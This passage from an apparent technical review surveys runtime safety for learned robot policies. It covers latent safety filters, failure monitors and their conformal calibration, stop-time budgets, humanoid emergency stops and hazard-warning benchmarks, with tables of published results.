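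Mootz and colleagues prove that the overlap is the smallest share of safe transitions a filter can refuse if it makes one decision per cell and accepts no hazard in the data. Such a filter must refuse every cell that contains a hazard, along with any safe transitions in that cell. Refusing only those cells achieves the minimum.

The overlap depends on the size of the cells. If every transition had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any encoder. It is therefore useful for comparing encoders at the same resolution, but has little meaning by itself. A practical filter uses a classifier that computes a danger score from the exact latent and action, so it can often separate safe transitions from hazards within a cell.

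Mootz and colleagues give a conformal bound for this practical filter. They collect the danger scores of n held-out hazards and choose δ, the highest rate at which the filter may accept a hazard. The threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down, and the filter refuses any action that scores at or above it. With n = 598 and δ = 2%, k is 11. A new hazard from the same source as the held-out ones is equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the ranking, so the chance that it scores below the threshold is at most 11/599, or 1.8%.

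This bound holds for any encoder and any classifier, though poor ones refuse more safe actions. It applies to a single action rather than a whole run, and only to hazards like those used for calibration. In this study, those hazards came from random actions, so the bound doesn't strictly cover the actions that a planner proposes.

Mootz and colleagues compared encoders in a simulation where a planner pushes a ball through a U-shaped maze. A block stands at a random place in the maze and appears only in the camera image. If the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes. They built three versions of the filter, all with δ = 2%. In the first, the classifier uses the latent of an ordinary world model. In the second, the safety labels also help train the world model. The third leaves the world model unchanged and adds a separate encoder that learns only from the safety labels.

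| Encoder behind the filter | Overlap | Hazards accepted | Hazards due to the block accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world model | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 48% of all runs ended in a collision, compared with 7% with the separate encoder. Fewer runs ended in a collision with the other two filters (4% and 1%), largely because those filters stopped the ball in most runs.

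The ordinary world model had discarded almost all information about the block. Mootz and colleagues showed this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same push safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter on the ordinary latent never distinguished the two scenes, while the separate encoder's filter was correct on both scenes in 86% of the pairs. The first filter still met its 2% target because the target was an average over all hazards, which masked its poor performance with the block. A household robot could have the same problem if its world model discards a small object such as a glass.

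In this comparison, which covers one maze and one kind of world model, the choice of encoder mattered most for strict filters. When Mootz and colleagues allowed the filters to accept 20% of hazards, all three rejected about 4% of safe actions. When they allowed only 0.2% of hazards, the filter with the separate encoder rejected 28% of safe actions, and the other two rejected about two thirds.

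## How monitors decide that something is wrong

At each step, most detect-then-stop monitors compute a single score from the camera images, joint readings and actions so far, rather than predicting where an action would lead, as a filter does. They raise an alarm the first time the score crosses a threshold, so designers need a score that rises when something goes wrong and a threshold that ordinary runs rarely reach.

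A monitor needs a definition of "wrong". Published tests often merge three different events: unfamiliar input, such as a new tablecloth; task failure, such as putting a cup in the wrong cupboard; and physical harm, such as knocking a glass off the table. Each can happen without the others. The robot may work normally with the new tablecloth, put the cup in the wrong cupboard without damaging it, or break a glass with its elbow while putting the cup in the right cupboard.

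Harm during a successful task is not rare. In the AEGIS tests without the filter, 50.9% of episodes succeeded but only 18.7% were free of collisions, so at least 32% of episodes were successful but included a collision. A benchmark that records only task outcomes counts these as successes.

### Plans that contradict each other

Many learned policies predict a chunk of future actions, carry out the first few and then predict again, so successive chunks overlap. If a policy predicts 16 actions and the robot executes 8, the second half of the old chunk covers the same moments as the first half of the new one. The two chunks usually agree there when the policy is working well and often differ when it is failing.

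Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, turns this into a score called STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency). At each step, STAC samples a batch of plans and measures the distance between the old and new distributions of actions where consecutive plans overlap. It compares distributions because two single plans could differ even when nothing is wrong. For example, a policy that can pass an obstacle on either side may sample a path to the left at one step and to the right at the next. STAC adds up the distances from the start of the run, so the score responds to both sudden reversals and persistent slight jitter. It requires a policy that plans ahead and a set of successful runs to set the threshold.

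STAC often misses mistakes when the robot's actions stay consistent. In simulated tests where the robot mostly stalled or drifted off in a consistent way, it caught only 44% of failures. Agia therefore adds a vision-language model, which receives the video so far, the task description and the time limit, and judges whether the robot is making progress. The combination, called Sentinel, caught 93% of these failures but raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. GPT-4o, one of the models in these tests, took 14 seconds on average to answer, which may be fast enough for a stalled robot but is too slow for one that is about to hit something.

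### Distance from the training data

Sampling many plans is slow when the policy is a large VLA, so *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) compares only the two plans the policy produces anyway. It divides the difference between them by the speed of the planned motion, because a one-centimetre mismatch matters more in a slow, precise movement than in a fast one.

VLA-FAIL combines this with a second score, taken from inside the network. The last layer of the VLA computes each action from a list of numbers called features. After fine-tuning the VLA, engineers run the fine-tuning data through it once more and record the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these features. During operation, the score for new features f is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

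(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

This measures how far f is from the mean, relative to how much the training features vary in that direction. If a single feature had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in training, a value of 4 would be four standard deviations from the mean and score 4² = 16. VLA-FAIL computes the distance separately for each action in the chunk and keeps the largest. The VLAs in this study generate actions from random noise, which also changes the features, so the monitor always uses the same noise sample for this measurement.

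VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either of its two scores, the plan comparison or the feature distance, crosses its threshold. Together, the scores add only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each prediction. The plan comparison worked well when the robot moved jerkily, and the feature distance worked well when the robot kept repeating a failed action. Both can miss a robot that stops smoothly or moves smoothly without following its instruction. VLA-FAIL needs no examples of failed runs, but it needs the fine-tuning data, which the robot's operator may not have.

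Two monitors from 2025 detect unfamiliar inputs. FAIL-Detect learns which image features are likely in successful runs, then scores how unlikely the features of a new run are. FIPER combines a score for how unfamiliar the images are with a measure of how much the policy's sampled actions vary.

Unfamiliar input is a poor sign of failure when the policy can handle it. In one of Agia's simulations, two robot arms successfully closed boxes of sizes absent from the training data in 41% of runs. Three monitors that compared image features with those from earlier successful runs raised false alarms in every one of these successful runs. STAC raised false alarms in only 7% of them.

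### Falling behind schedule

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, estimate how much of the task remains. They take successful demonstrations of length T and label each moment t with the fraction of time left, 1 − t/T, so no person has to label anything. Then they fit a linear function, called a probe, that predicts this fraction from the VLA's internal activations z:

ζ̂ = wᵀz + b

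The score at time t is ζ̂ − (1 − t/μ), where ζ̂ is the probe's estimate of the fraction of the task remaining and μ is the average duration of successful runs in seconds. The score measures how far the robot is behind schedule. If μ is 20 seconds, half of the task should remain after 10 seconds, so an estimate that 80% remains gives a score of 0.3. Evaluating the probe takes 0.026 milliseconds.

The expected remainder keeps falling whatever the robot does, so the score also rises in any run that takes much longer than average. The monitor therefore works partly as a timer, and a slow but careful run can look like a failure.

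Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how well the score separated failed moments from normal ones on six real tasks, using the AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen failed moment scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC averaged 0.78 across the tasks. It was 0.92 for moving an open candy bag without spilling, but 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, much worse than guessing. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spilled beans take up too little of the image to change the VLA's activations much. However, a probe trained only on other tasks reached 0.84 on the same pouring task, and they do not explain the difference. With 20 test runs per task, neither figure is very reliable.

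### Learning from failed runs

Engineers can train a classifier to recognise failures if they have recordings of them, but they usually know only how each run ended. SAFE, a classifier from 2025, is trained on labels that mark every moment of a failed run as a failure. Many of these labels are false. For example, a robot that picks up a carrot correctly and then misses the bowl did nothing wrong until the end.

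Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, use two training rules to teach a classifier to locate a failure without anyone marking when it began. The first is that the highest score in a failed run should exceed the highest score in a successful run by a set margin. The second is that, within each failed run, the average score after the score's sharpest rise should exceed the average before it by a margin.

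Their classifier improved balanced accuracy by up to 11.7 percentage points over the best earlier classifier. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm and the share of successful runs that don't, so random guessing gives 50%.

### Scoring an action before the robot takes it

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) scores both the present scene and the proposed action, because a robot can look fine even when its next action will cause a failure.

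ReAP has two parts, a detector and a predictor. The detector compresses the camera images into a short list of numbers and uses it to compute a risk between 0 and 1. It is trained on successful runs, where the target risk is always 0, and failed runs, where the target rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The predictor takes the detector's list and the policy's proposed actions, and predicts what the list will be up to ten control steps later. The detector's last layer then computes a risk from the predicted list. ReAP raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted risk crosses its threshold.

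To check whether the predictor uses the actions, Liu and colleagues replaced them with actions from a different run of the same task. The predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67%.

The predictor is a small world model, which makes ReAP similar to the latent filters in the previous section. A latent filter, however, estimates whether its fallback policy could still prevent a failure after the action. ReAP has no fallback policy and instead estimates whether the scene after the action will resemble scenes from failed runs.

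In simulation, ReAP's alarms came before the start of the failure by an average of 8% of the run's length with one VLA and 5% with another. These averages exclude the failures it missed, and they rely on failure start times that another AI model estimated from images of the runs.

### Setting the threshold from 99 successful runs

Most of these monitors can use conformal calibration to set the threshold. Suppose engineers want false alarms in at most 5% of successful runs. They record 99 successful runs, note the highest score in each, and sort these scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the 95th score, and the monitor raises an alarm when a score exceeds it.

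If the next successful run comes from the same source as the 99 earlier ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in one of the top five places, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. In general, with n runs and a target false-alarm rate of δ, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up. The argument works for any score, even a poor one.

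Calibration has to use each run's highest score, because one crossing at any moment is enough for a false alarm. Some engineers instead set a separate threshold for each moment, so that 5% of successful runs exceed it at that moment, but many more than 5% may then exceed at least one of these thresholds during the run. When Liu and colleagues calibrated ReAP's detector moment by moment, its first alarm in failed runs came 15% of the way through on average rather than 45%, but its balanced accuracy fell from 74% to 62%.

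Combining scores also raises the false-alarm rate. If two scores each have a false-alarm bound of 5% and either can trigger the alarm, the bound for the pair is 10%. In one test of ReAP, Liu and colleagues allowed a false-alarm rate of 15% for each part, and 21 of 75 successful runs (28%) triggered an alarm.

The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the engineers might have recorded. For a particular set, the true rate will usually be between 2% and 10%. With fewer runs the range is wider, and with fewer than 19 no threshold based on their scores can guarantee 5%. Agia calibrated a monitor for a real chair-pushing robot on 10 successful runs, which are too few to guarantee a rate below 9%. Even a true rate of 5% may be too high in a home, since a robot that does 20 chores a day would stop needlessly about once a day.

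### What failed runs would add

The calibration used no failed runs, so the bound doesn't limit how many failures the monitor misses. If the score were a random number unrelated to the robot, conformal calibration would still keep false alarms to 5% of successful runs. But the monitor would also flag only 5% of failed runs and miss the other 95%.

With labelled failures, engineers can also bound the probability of missing a failure, as Mootz and colleagues did for the hazards that their filter accepts. For example, given 99 failed runs, engineers can take the highest score from each run and set the threshold at the fifth lowest of these scores. A new failure from the same source then has a 5% probability of staying below the threshold and being missed.

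The two thresholds will usually differ. For example, the successful runs might give a threshold of 0.60 and the failed runs 0.35. A threshold of 0.60 meets the false-alarm target, but perhaps 40 of the 99 failed runs never trigger an alarm. At 0.35 the monitor catches almost all failures, but perhaps 30 of the 99 successful runs also trigger an alarm. No single threshold meets both targets, so the engineers need a better score or have to accept more errors of one kind. Without the failed runs, they would have chosen 0.60 without knowing about the 40 missed failures.

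Engineers can also use failed runs to check whether alarms come early enough. They can mark the last moment in each run when an alarm would still have helped, and use only the highest score up to that moment. The bound then covers late alarms as well as missing ones.

Such data are hard to collect because someone has to let the robot drop, spill or break things. The bound also applies only to the average over the collected failures, so if 2% of them involve a falling knife, a monitor could miss all of those and still meet a 5% miss-rate target.

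### Do monitors need a model?

None of the monitors in this section needs equations for how the robot and its surroundings move. The common claim that monitors, unlike filters, need no model is correct only in that sense, because several of them contain another kind of model. For example, ReAP learns to predict the effects of actions, and VLA-FAIL models the distribution of features in the training data.

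*ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a geometric model to check whether the camera images, joint readings and recent actions are consistent. It uses the joint angles and a model of the camera to calculate the gripper's expected position and motion in the image, then compares these with what the camera shows. If the arm moves but the image doesn't change, the image is probably out of date. ActFovea requires no training, but it works best with an accurate description of the arm's geometry and a calibrated camera.

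The other monitors rely on data instead of the equations a filter uses, so unrepresentative data make them unreliable, just as a wrong braking rate makes a filter unreliable. The conformal bound holds only if new runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. A different kitchen, a new gripper or an updated policy breaks this assumption, and the calculation does not show that it has been broken.

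In Agia's tests with the boxes, the three feature monitors had thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate, and they stayed at or close to it with boxes of familiar sizes. With new sizes, their false-alarm rate was 100%. STAC's rate rose only from 6% to 7%, though the bound did not guarantee this.

Many published tests do not examine this problem. Seligmann and colleagues drew their calibration and test runs from the same pool. Liu and colleagues tested ReAP on three tasks absent from its training data, but they set new thresholds with runs of those tasks. Balanced accuracy was still only 68%. A household robot can be recalibrated this way only after it has completed enough successful runs in its new home.

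### Results from 2025 and 2026

Every row in the table measures task failure except the last, which measures the response to a corrupted input. OpenVLA and π0 are VLAs older than π0.5. Liu and colleagues ran all the monitors in the OpenVLA and π0 rows themselves, and the false-alarm rates in those rows are calculated from the balanced accuracies and detection counts they published.

| Monitor and test | Failures caught | False alarms | Balanced accuracy | Average time of first alarm |
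|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC, simulated boxes of new sizes | 99% | 7% | 96% | 14.7 s |
| Distance of the policy's image features, same boxes | 100% | 100% | 50% | 1.6 s |
| Sentinel, pushing a real chair (20 runs) | 100% | 10% | 95% | 9.6 s |
| VLA-FAIL, six real tasks with two VLAs | 33–100% | 0–33% | 67–95% | no single figure |
| Progress probe, six simulated tasks | 64% | 5% | 80% | 60% of the run |
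| ReAP, OpenVLA on LIBERO-10 | 81% | 27% | 77% | 33% of the run |
| SAFE, OpenVLA on LIBERO-10 | 49% | 12% | 69% | 64% of the run |
| FIPER, OpenVLA on LIBERO-10 | 68% | 7% | 81% | 81% of the run |
| FAIL-Detect, OpenVLA on LIBERO-10 | 30% | 24% | 53% | 81% of the run |
| ReAP, π0 on LIBERO-10 | 78% | 5% | 87% | 40% of the run |
| ActFovea, frozen camera image | 100% | not reported | not reported | almost at once |

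The times in the OpenVLA and π0 rows are averages over five threshold settings, with each missed failure treated as an alarm at the end of the run. The time for the progress probe covers only the failures it caught.

An early alarm is of little use if the monitor also raises many false alarms. The feature distance, for example, was the fastest monitor on the boxes because it raised an alarm in every run. FIPER had a higher balanced accuracy than ReAP with OpenVLA, but its alarms came on average almost half a run's length after the estimated start of the failure. The wide ranges for VLA-FAIL are probably due to its small calibration sets. With 20 runs per task, a single unusual run could set the threshold.

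The rankings also change with the policy. STAC did well on the small policies Agia designed it for, but Bhardwaj and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.48 for it on π0.5 in simulation, no better than guessing. In the same study, FAIL-Detect fell from 0.90 to 0.63 on tasks missing from its training data, while the progress probe stayed at about 0.90. An engineer who wants to use one of these monitors has to retest it with the robot's own policy and tasks.

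To test ActFovea, Yu and colleagues froze the camera image in 2,000 simulated runs. The monitor halted the robot in all of them, after an average of two more small movements. Success in undisturbed runs stayed at about 93%, which suggests that the monitor rarely stops the robot unnecessarily. Yu and colleagues do not report whether the robot touched or damaged anything before it stopped.

None of these studies reports physical harm as a separate result. Bhardwaj and colleagues come closest in their real-world tasks, where spilling candy or coffee beans counts as a failure, but so does misplacing a block. To build a monitor for harm, engineers would have to label collisions, spills and drops separately from task outcomes, and remove harmful runs from the "successful" ones before calibration. Otherwise, if a robot often bumps into glasses while completing a task, the threshold will be set so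 that those bumps count as normal.

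## Whether the robot stops in time after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the robot stops before the damage happens. Many monitor tests don't measure whether it does, because they count an alarm as correct even if it comes too late, such as when a glass is already falling.

### The time budget

Four things take time between the onset of a hazard and a standstill. The monitor waits for enough evidence, the computer processes the images and the score, the stop command travels to the motors, and the robot brakes. The robot stops in time if

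t_detection + t_computation + t_transmission + t_braking < t_harm

where t_detection is the wait for evidence and t_harm is the time to harm.

At 0.5 m/s, the gripper from the earlier examples needs 0.25 seconds and 6.25 cm to brake. If 0.3 seconds pass before the brakes engage, the gripper travels another 15 cm at full speed, so it needs 21.25 cm in total to stop. Doubling the braking rate would shorten that distance by only 3.1 cm, whereas halving the delay would shorten it by 7.5 cm.

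For a fixed obstacle, the time inequality is stricter than necessary. At constant speed, the gripper would reach a glass 21.25 cm away in 0.425 seconds. Stopping takes 0.55 seconds, but the gripper still stops just at the glass because it travels a shorter distance as it slows. When engineers know the distance to the obstacle, they can compare distances instead: vτ + v²/(2a) ≤ d, where τ is the delay before braking.

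The delay has to include everything between the event and the change in the robot's motion. Tsai and colleagues point out that a high command rate does not ensure a short delay, because actions the robot has already committed to add to it. If a robot carries out eight actions at 20 per second before it responds to new information, this can add 0.4 seconds.

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists late fault detection and slow processing of a stop request as separate hazards and rates both as high. Infrequent sensor readings and heavy signal smoothing delay detection, while slow speech recognition or a stalled user interface delays the stop. The remedies are a fixed maximum detection time for faults and a dedicated channel with a bounded response time for stop requests.

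Filters need a margin for delay too. Gao and colleagues note that the robot and its surroundings keep changing while the computer works, so a planned target can be outdated before the robot acts on it. If sensing, computation and transmission take 0.08 seconds, the gripper moves 4 cm in that time. The safety value becomes

V = d − vτ − v²/(2a)

and the filter has to start braking 10.25 cm from the glass instead of 6.25 cm. This formula assumes that the gripper keeps its speed during the delay. If it may be speeding up, the filter has to work out its future speed from the commands already sent.

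Unlike a filter, a monitor on the same robot also has to wait for evidence of a fault. If that wait lasts 0.22 seconds, the monitor's total delay is 0.3 seconds, and it can protect the glass only if the fault begins at least 21.25 cm away.

### How much time the wait for evidence costs

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* measures in simulation how much safety is lost by waiting. The VLA π0.5 controlled an arm at 20 steps per second in three tasks: opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a plate and putting a wine bottle on a rack. Each run lasted up to 300 steps, or 15 seconds. The researchers introduced six faults. Three rotated the policy's horizontal motion commands by 90°, 137° or 180°, and a fourth combined the 90° rotation with a dead zone that ignored small commands. The other two pushed the hand with a constant force of 10 or 25 newtons. Testing each fault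 from ten starting positions per task gave 180 faulty runs. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace.

The monitor uses a learned barrier B that is high where the robot is unsafe, unlike the h of a barrier filter, which is high where the robot is safe. B is never negative, it is at least 1 outside the workspace, and on average it should not rise from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the chance that the robot ever leaves the workspace is at most the value of B at the start. For each task, B is a small neural network trained on 20 fault-free runs and some artificial unsafe states. The learned B may be wrong, so the monitor tests whether it rises on average.

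The test works like a series of bets. The monitor starts with a capital of M = 1 and bets that B will rise. After each step it updates the capital:

M ← M(1 + λδ)

Here δ is the change in B and λ is the stake, which the monitor sets before each step from recent changes in B. If B has mostly been falling, the stake is zero. If B does not rise on average, no rule for setting the stakes can make M grow on average, and the probability that M ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.1, the monitor can raise an alarm at M = 10 and keep false alarms to at most 10% of runs. Unlike conformal calibration, this method needs no separate calibration runs, but the bound holds only while the barrier is valid.

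Capital takes time to grow. If it grew by a steady 5% per step, it would reach 10 after 48 steps, or 2.4 seconds. To get earlier alarms, engineers can let the threshold vary over the run:

threshold at step t = a^(300 − t)/α

For the stop experiment, the researchers set a to slightly below 1, so that the threshold starts at 3.7 and rises to 10. At 5% growth per step, the alarm would come after 29 steps, or 1.45 seconds, but the bound on false alarms rises from 10% to 27%. If a is above 1, the threshold starts high and falls to 10. This avoids alarms from brief fluctuations early in a run, but at the same growth rate the alarm would come after 102 steps.

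Without the protective stop, the arm left the workspace in 83 of the 180 faulty runs and completed the task in 12.

| Threshold during the run | Bound on false alarms | Faulty runs with an alarm | Runs that left the workspace despite the stop | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7, rising to 10 | 27% | 137 | 19 | 10 |
| 10 throughout | 10% | 131 | 40 | 10 |
| 546, falling to 10 | 10% | 63 | 65 | 12 |

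Switching from the rising threshold to the constant one removed the alarm from only 6 runs, but 21 more runs left the workspace. Most of those 21 therefore had an alarm that came too late. Counting alarms alone would have made the two thresholds look almost equally good.

Even the rising threshold was too slow for some faults. The 25-newton force still drove the arm out in 7 of 30 runs, down from 20 without the stop. The fastest exits took less than two seconds. Alarms that preceded an exit came a median of 52 steps (2.6 seconds) ahead, which is plenty of time for an arm to brake. The main limitation was therefore detection rather than braking.

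Fault-free runs had no alarms at any of the three settings, but some alarms in faulty runs were unnecessary. The 10-newton force never pushed the arm out of the workspace, but it triggered an alarm in 15 of 30 runs. An alarm means the barrier no longer fits the observed motion, which can happen even when the arm is in no danger of leaving the workspace. The stops in these runs reduced the number of completed tasks from 12 to 10.

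Few tasks succeeded with or without the stop, because the faults had usually ruined them already. Without a fault, the policy completed 26 of 30 tasks. The researchers used recordings of three additional runs to estimate how a fault distorted the motion, then corrected the policy's commands. The corrected policy completed 101 of the 180 tasks and left the workspace once. Early alarms can make this correction harder because they cut the recordings short. On the bowl task with the two largest rotations, 1 of 20 corrected runs succeeded when the recordings came from runs with the rising threshold, compared with 16 of 20 when they came from runs with the constant threshold.

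Leaving the box is also only a stand-in for harm. An arm can knock over the wine bottle without leaving its workspace.

### Recognising a household hazard too late

Many household accidents happen faster than a large model can analyse them. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models on 438 videos, made with a simulator and a video generator, of robots doing something dangerous at home. Annotators marked when the movement towards danger becomes visible in each video, when harm becomes very likely (the point of no return) and when the impact occurs. A warning is in time if it comes after the danger becomes visible and at least 0.2 seconds before the point of no return.

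| System | Before any visible danger | In time | Too late, but before the impact | After the impact or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 54% | 22% | 15% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 15% | 9% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 38% | 14% | 19% | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 11% | 7% | 26% | 55% |
| HD-Guard | 25% | 15% | 28% | 32% |

InternVL3.5-8B had the best overall score, 28.4 out of 100, but it warned in time in only 22% of the videos. More than half of its warnings came before any sign of danger was visible. Every video contains a hazard, so the benchmark cannot measure how often a model would stop a robot that is doing nothing dangerous, but the early warnings suggest this would happen often. Newer models may recognise more hazards, but they also need time to compute an answer.

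Pu and colleagues built HD-Guard to reduce that time. A small model labels each camera frame green, yellow or red. A red label stops the robot immediately, while a yellow one triggers a larger model that reasons about the scene as the small one continues monitoring. HD-Guard scored 24.9 with an average latency of 3.10 seconds. Qwen3-Omni, a large model used alone, scored 19.4 and took 6.25 seconds. Three seconds is still long in a home, since a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about 5 m in that time.

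In one case, a robot waters a plant on a balcony and spills water on a radio. The small model detected the spill at 2.33 seconds, and the water reached the radio at 2.60 seconds. But stopping the robot took another 1.56 seconds, so it halted only at 3.89 seconds. To prevent the damage, the small model would have had to detect the hazard by 1.04 seconds. The larger model finished at 8.11 seconds and wrongly classified the scene as safe.

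In another video, a robot lowers frozen food into hot oil. The point of no return comes 0.4 seconds after the first visible sign of danger, and HD-Guard ordered the stop 0.12 seconds too late. When a robot put a sealed container in a microwave, the order came 1.9 seconds after the annotated point of no return. Pu and colleagues argue that this accident was probably still preventable, because such hazards develop slowly. A slow model can therefore help prevent overheating, but not a splash of hot oil.

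### Measured delays on a humanoid robot

Industrial safety systems detect people much faster. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) built one for a two-legged Unitree G1 that carries small cubes between two stations. A light curtain, a row of light beams, guards the open side of the 3 × 1.5 m workspace. When a person or the robot interrupts a beam, a safety controller sends a stop command over a wireless link.

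| Step | Delay | Source of the figure | Can established methods certify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the interruption | 11 ms | data sheet | yes |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms | configuration | yes |
| Safety controller decides | 15–40 ms | measurement | yes |
| Wireless link carries the command | 30–39 ms, with a limit of 192 ms | measurement; the limit is configured | yes |
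| Robot receives the command | 5–20 ms | measurement | no |
| Robot reaches a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 ms | measurement | no |

The longest measured or specified delays add up to 1.12 seconds, which Ding and colleagues round to 1.1. That sum includes 39 milliseconds for the wireless link, but the system allows up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the connection as lost. A worst-case calculation should use that limit, which raises the total to 1.27 seconds.

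The researchers deliberately interrupted the communication in 12 trials. The robot came to a balanced standstill every time, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. However, 12 trials without a fall are still compatible with a true fall rate of up to about 20%.

The stopping time determines how far from the danger the light curtain has to stand. The industrial standard ISO 13855 gives the distance as

S = KT + C

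where K is a person's approach speed, T the total stopping time, and C an allowance for how far a hand can reach through before the curtain detects it. For a walking person K is 1.6 m/s, so KT is 1.8 m with a stopping time of 1.12 seconds and 2.0 m with 1.27 seconds. Both are more than the shorter side of the workspace. If the robot walks towards the person, the distance has to be larger still.

"Yes" in the table means that established methods can assess a step. Ding and colleagues have not yet calculated a failure rate for their own installation. For comparison, they cite a Siemens emergency stop for ordinary machines, which uses two switches to cut the power and has a calculated rate of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or one in about 136 million hours. The humanoid has no such switches and relies on a balancing policy whose failure rate nobody has established. The computer that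 receives its stop command is not safety-rated either. These uncertified steps account for 91% of the 1.12-second total.

### Cutting power or stopping under control

The standard EN 60204-1 defines three categories of stop. Category 0 removes power immediately. Category 1 uses power to bring the machine to a halt and then removes it. Category 2 stops the machine the same way but leaves the power on.

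Cutting power is easy to certify because it works even if the software has failed. It suits a fixed arm whose joint brakes engage without power, but it makes a walking robot fall over. Ding and colleagues therefore command a balanced stance and keep the motors powered. They tentatively compare this to a Category 1 stop, although a robot that needs power to stay standing is closer to Category 2. If the balancing software fails during or after the stop, the robot can still fall.

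A walking robot with one foot in the air usually has to finish the step before it can stand still, so its stopping time depends on when in the stride the alarm comes. Engineers therefore have to use the longest stopping time for any point in the stride. They cannot shorten it just by braking harder, because braking too hard can topple the robot.

The stopping movement can cause a collision. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, the emergency stop brought a G1 into an upright stance with its arms in a fixed position, without taking nearby objects into account. Interrupting steady walking was mostly safe. Most failed stops happened because the upper body hit something, and the risk was highest while the robot was picking up or putting down an object.

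The monitor, which predicts whether a stop would succeed, correctly classified 94.1% of the unsafe states and 70.0% of the safe ones in five new recordings from the real robot. It would therefore have triggered a stop in 30% of the safe states. In simulation, with one threshold, it correctly classified 99.4% of the unsafe states but only 62.1% of the safe ones. When the floor had higher friction than in training, the robot could trip over its own feet while stopping, and the share of unsafe states that the monitor classified correctly fell from 88.8% to 74.7%.

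SIL 2, an industrial grade for the reliability of a safety function, applies to the whole stop function, including sensors and computers. Sun and colleagues go too far in arguing that more than 99% is enough for this grade, because that figure refers to simulated states. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the monitor, argue more cautiously that a learned monitor alone cannot provide the evidence for certification.

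A robot arm doesn't have to balance, but stopping can cause harm there too. If the arm freezes while pouring from a kettle, the water keeps flowing until the cup overflows or the water level drops below the spout. Likewise, locking the joints at 2.33 seconds would not have stopped the water from the watering can on the balcony. The arm has to tilt the vessel back first, and the time budget has to include this movement.

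Hynninen and Kyrki's spill-free stop depends on a model of how the liquid moves, so a monitor that can raise an alarm without a dynamics model may still need one for the stop.

Locking the joints is also the wrong response when the robot's hand is pressing a person's arm against a table. If the hand is pressing with 50 newtons when the brakes lock, the force stays close to 50 newtons until the robot or the person can move away. Cutting the power to a robot arm without brakes may be worse, because the arm's weight can add to the force. The robot has to reduce the force and back away in a direction that frees the person, and it needs powered motors and a working controller to do so.

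## What contact does to filters and monitors in household tasks

Many of the filters described so far keep the robot away from everything except the object it has to handle. Such a filter would prevent a robot from wiping a table, because the robot has to press on the table. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) defines a task as contact-rich if it needs sustained, changing contact in which motion and force depend closely on each other. Cutting vegetables and turning an object between the fingers meet this definition, but carrying a cup doesn't, because the grip stays the same once the fingers have closed.

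### Why touch is hard to model

The contact force is zero until the robot's hand touches something, but after that a small movement can change it a great deal. If a surface behaves like a spring, the force is its stiffness times the depth to which the hand presses it in. Pressing 1 mm into a sponge with a stiffness of 500 N/m therefore takes 0.5 newtons, while pressing 1 mm into a worktop with a stiffness of 50,000 N/m takes 50 newtons. A camera can't measure stiffness and often can't locate a surface to within a millimetre.

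Friction is just as hard to see. A 300-gram glass weighs 2.9 newtons, so two fingers gripping it must each support about 1.5 newtons. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, each finger must press with at least 3.7 newtons to keep the glass from slipping. If the glass is wet and the coefficient drops to 0.2, each finger must press with at least 7.4 newtons. A robot that presses with 5 newtons per finger will therefore drop the glass when it is wet, even though the same grip holds it when dry.

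Zhang and colleagues explain why these properties cause trouble for barrier filters in particular. The equations of motion switch abruptly as the hand goes from free motion to impact, sticking or sliding, so a single smooth barrier that is valid before the switch may be invalid after it. Force limits also tend to have a high relative degree, so the robot's current action affects them only indirectly. For example, the obvious barrier for a force limit, h = F_max − F, stays at its full margin until the instant of touch, even if the hand is about to hit the worktop at full speed.

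A no-collision rule would forbid wiping a table, but if engineers take the table out of the failure set, the filter lets the hand slam into it. Researchers have therefore tried limits on force, energy, and outcomes such as a dropped object.

### Turning a force limit into a position limit

If engineers know a surface's position and stiffness, they can convert a force limit into a depth limit and use an ordinary position barrier. With a 5-newton limit, the hand may press the sponge in by 5/500 m, or 1 cm. On the worktop it may press in only 0.1 mm, which is less than a tenth of the median position error that Bolla measured for an established object-locating method. The conversion is therefore useful mainly for soft surfaces. If the surface is twice as stiff as assumed, the force can reach twice the limit.

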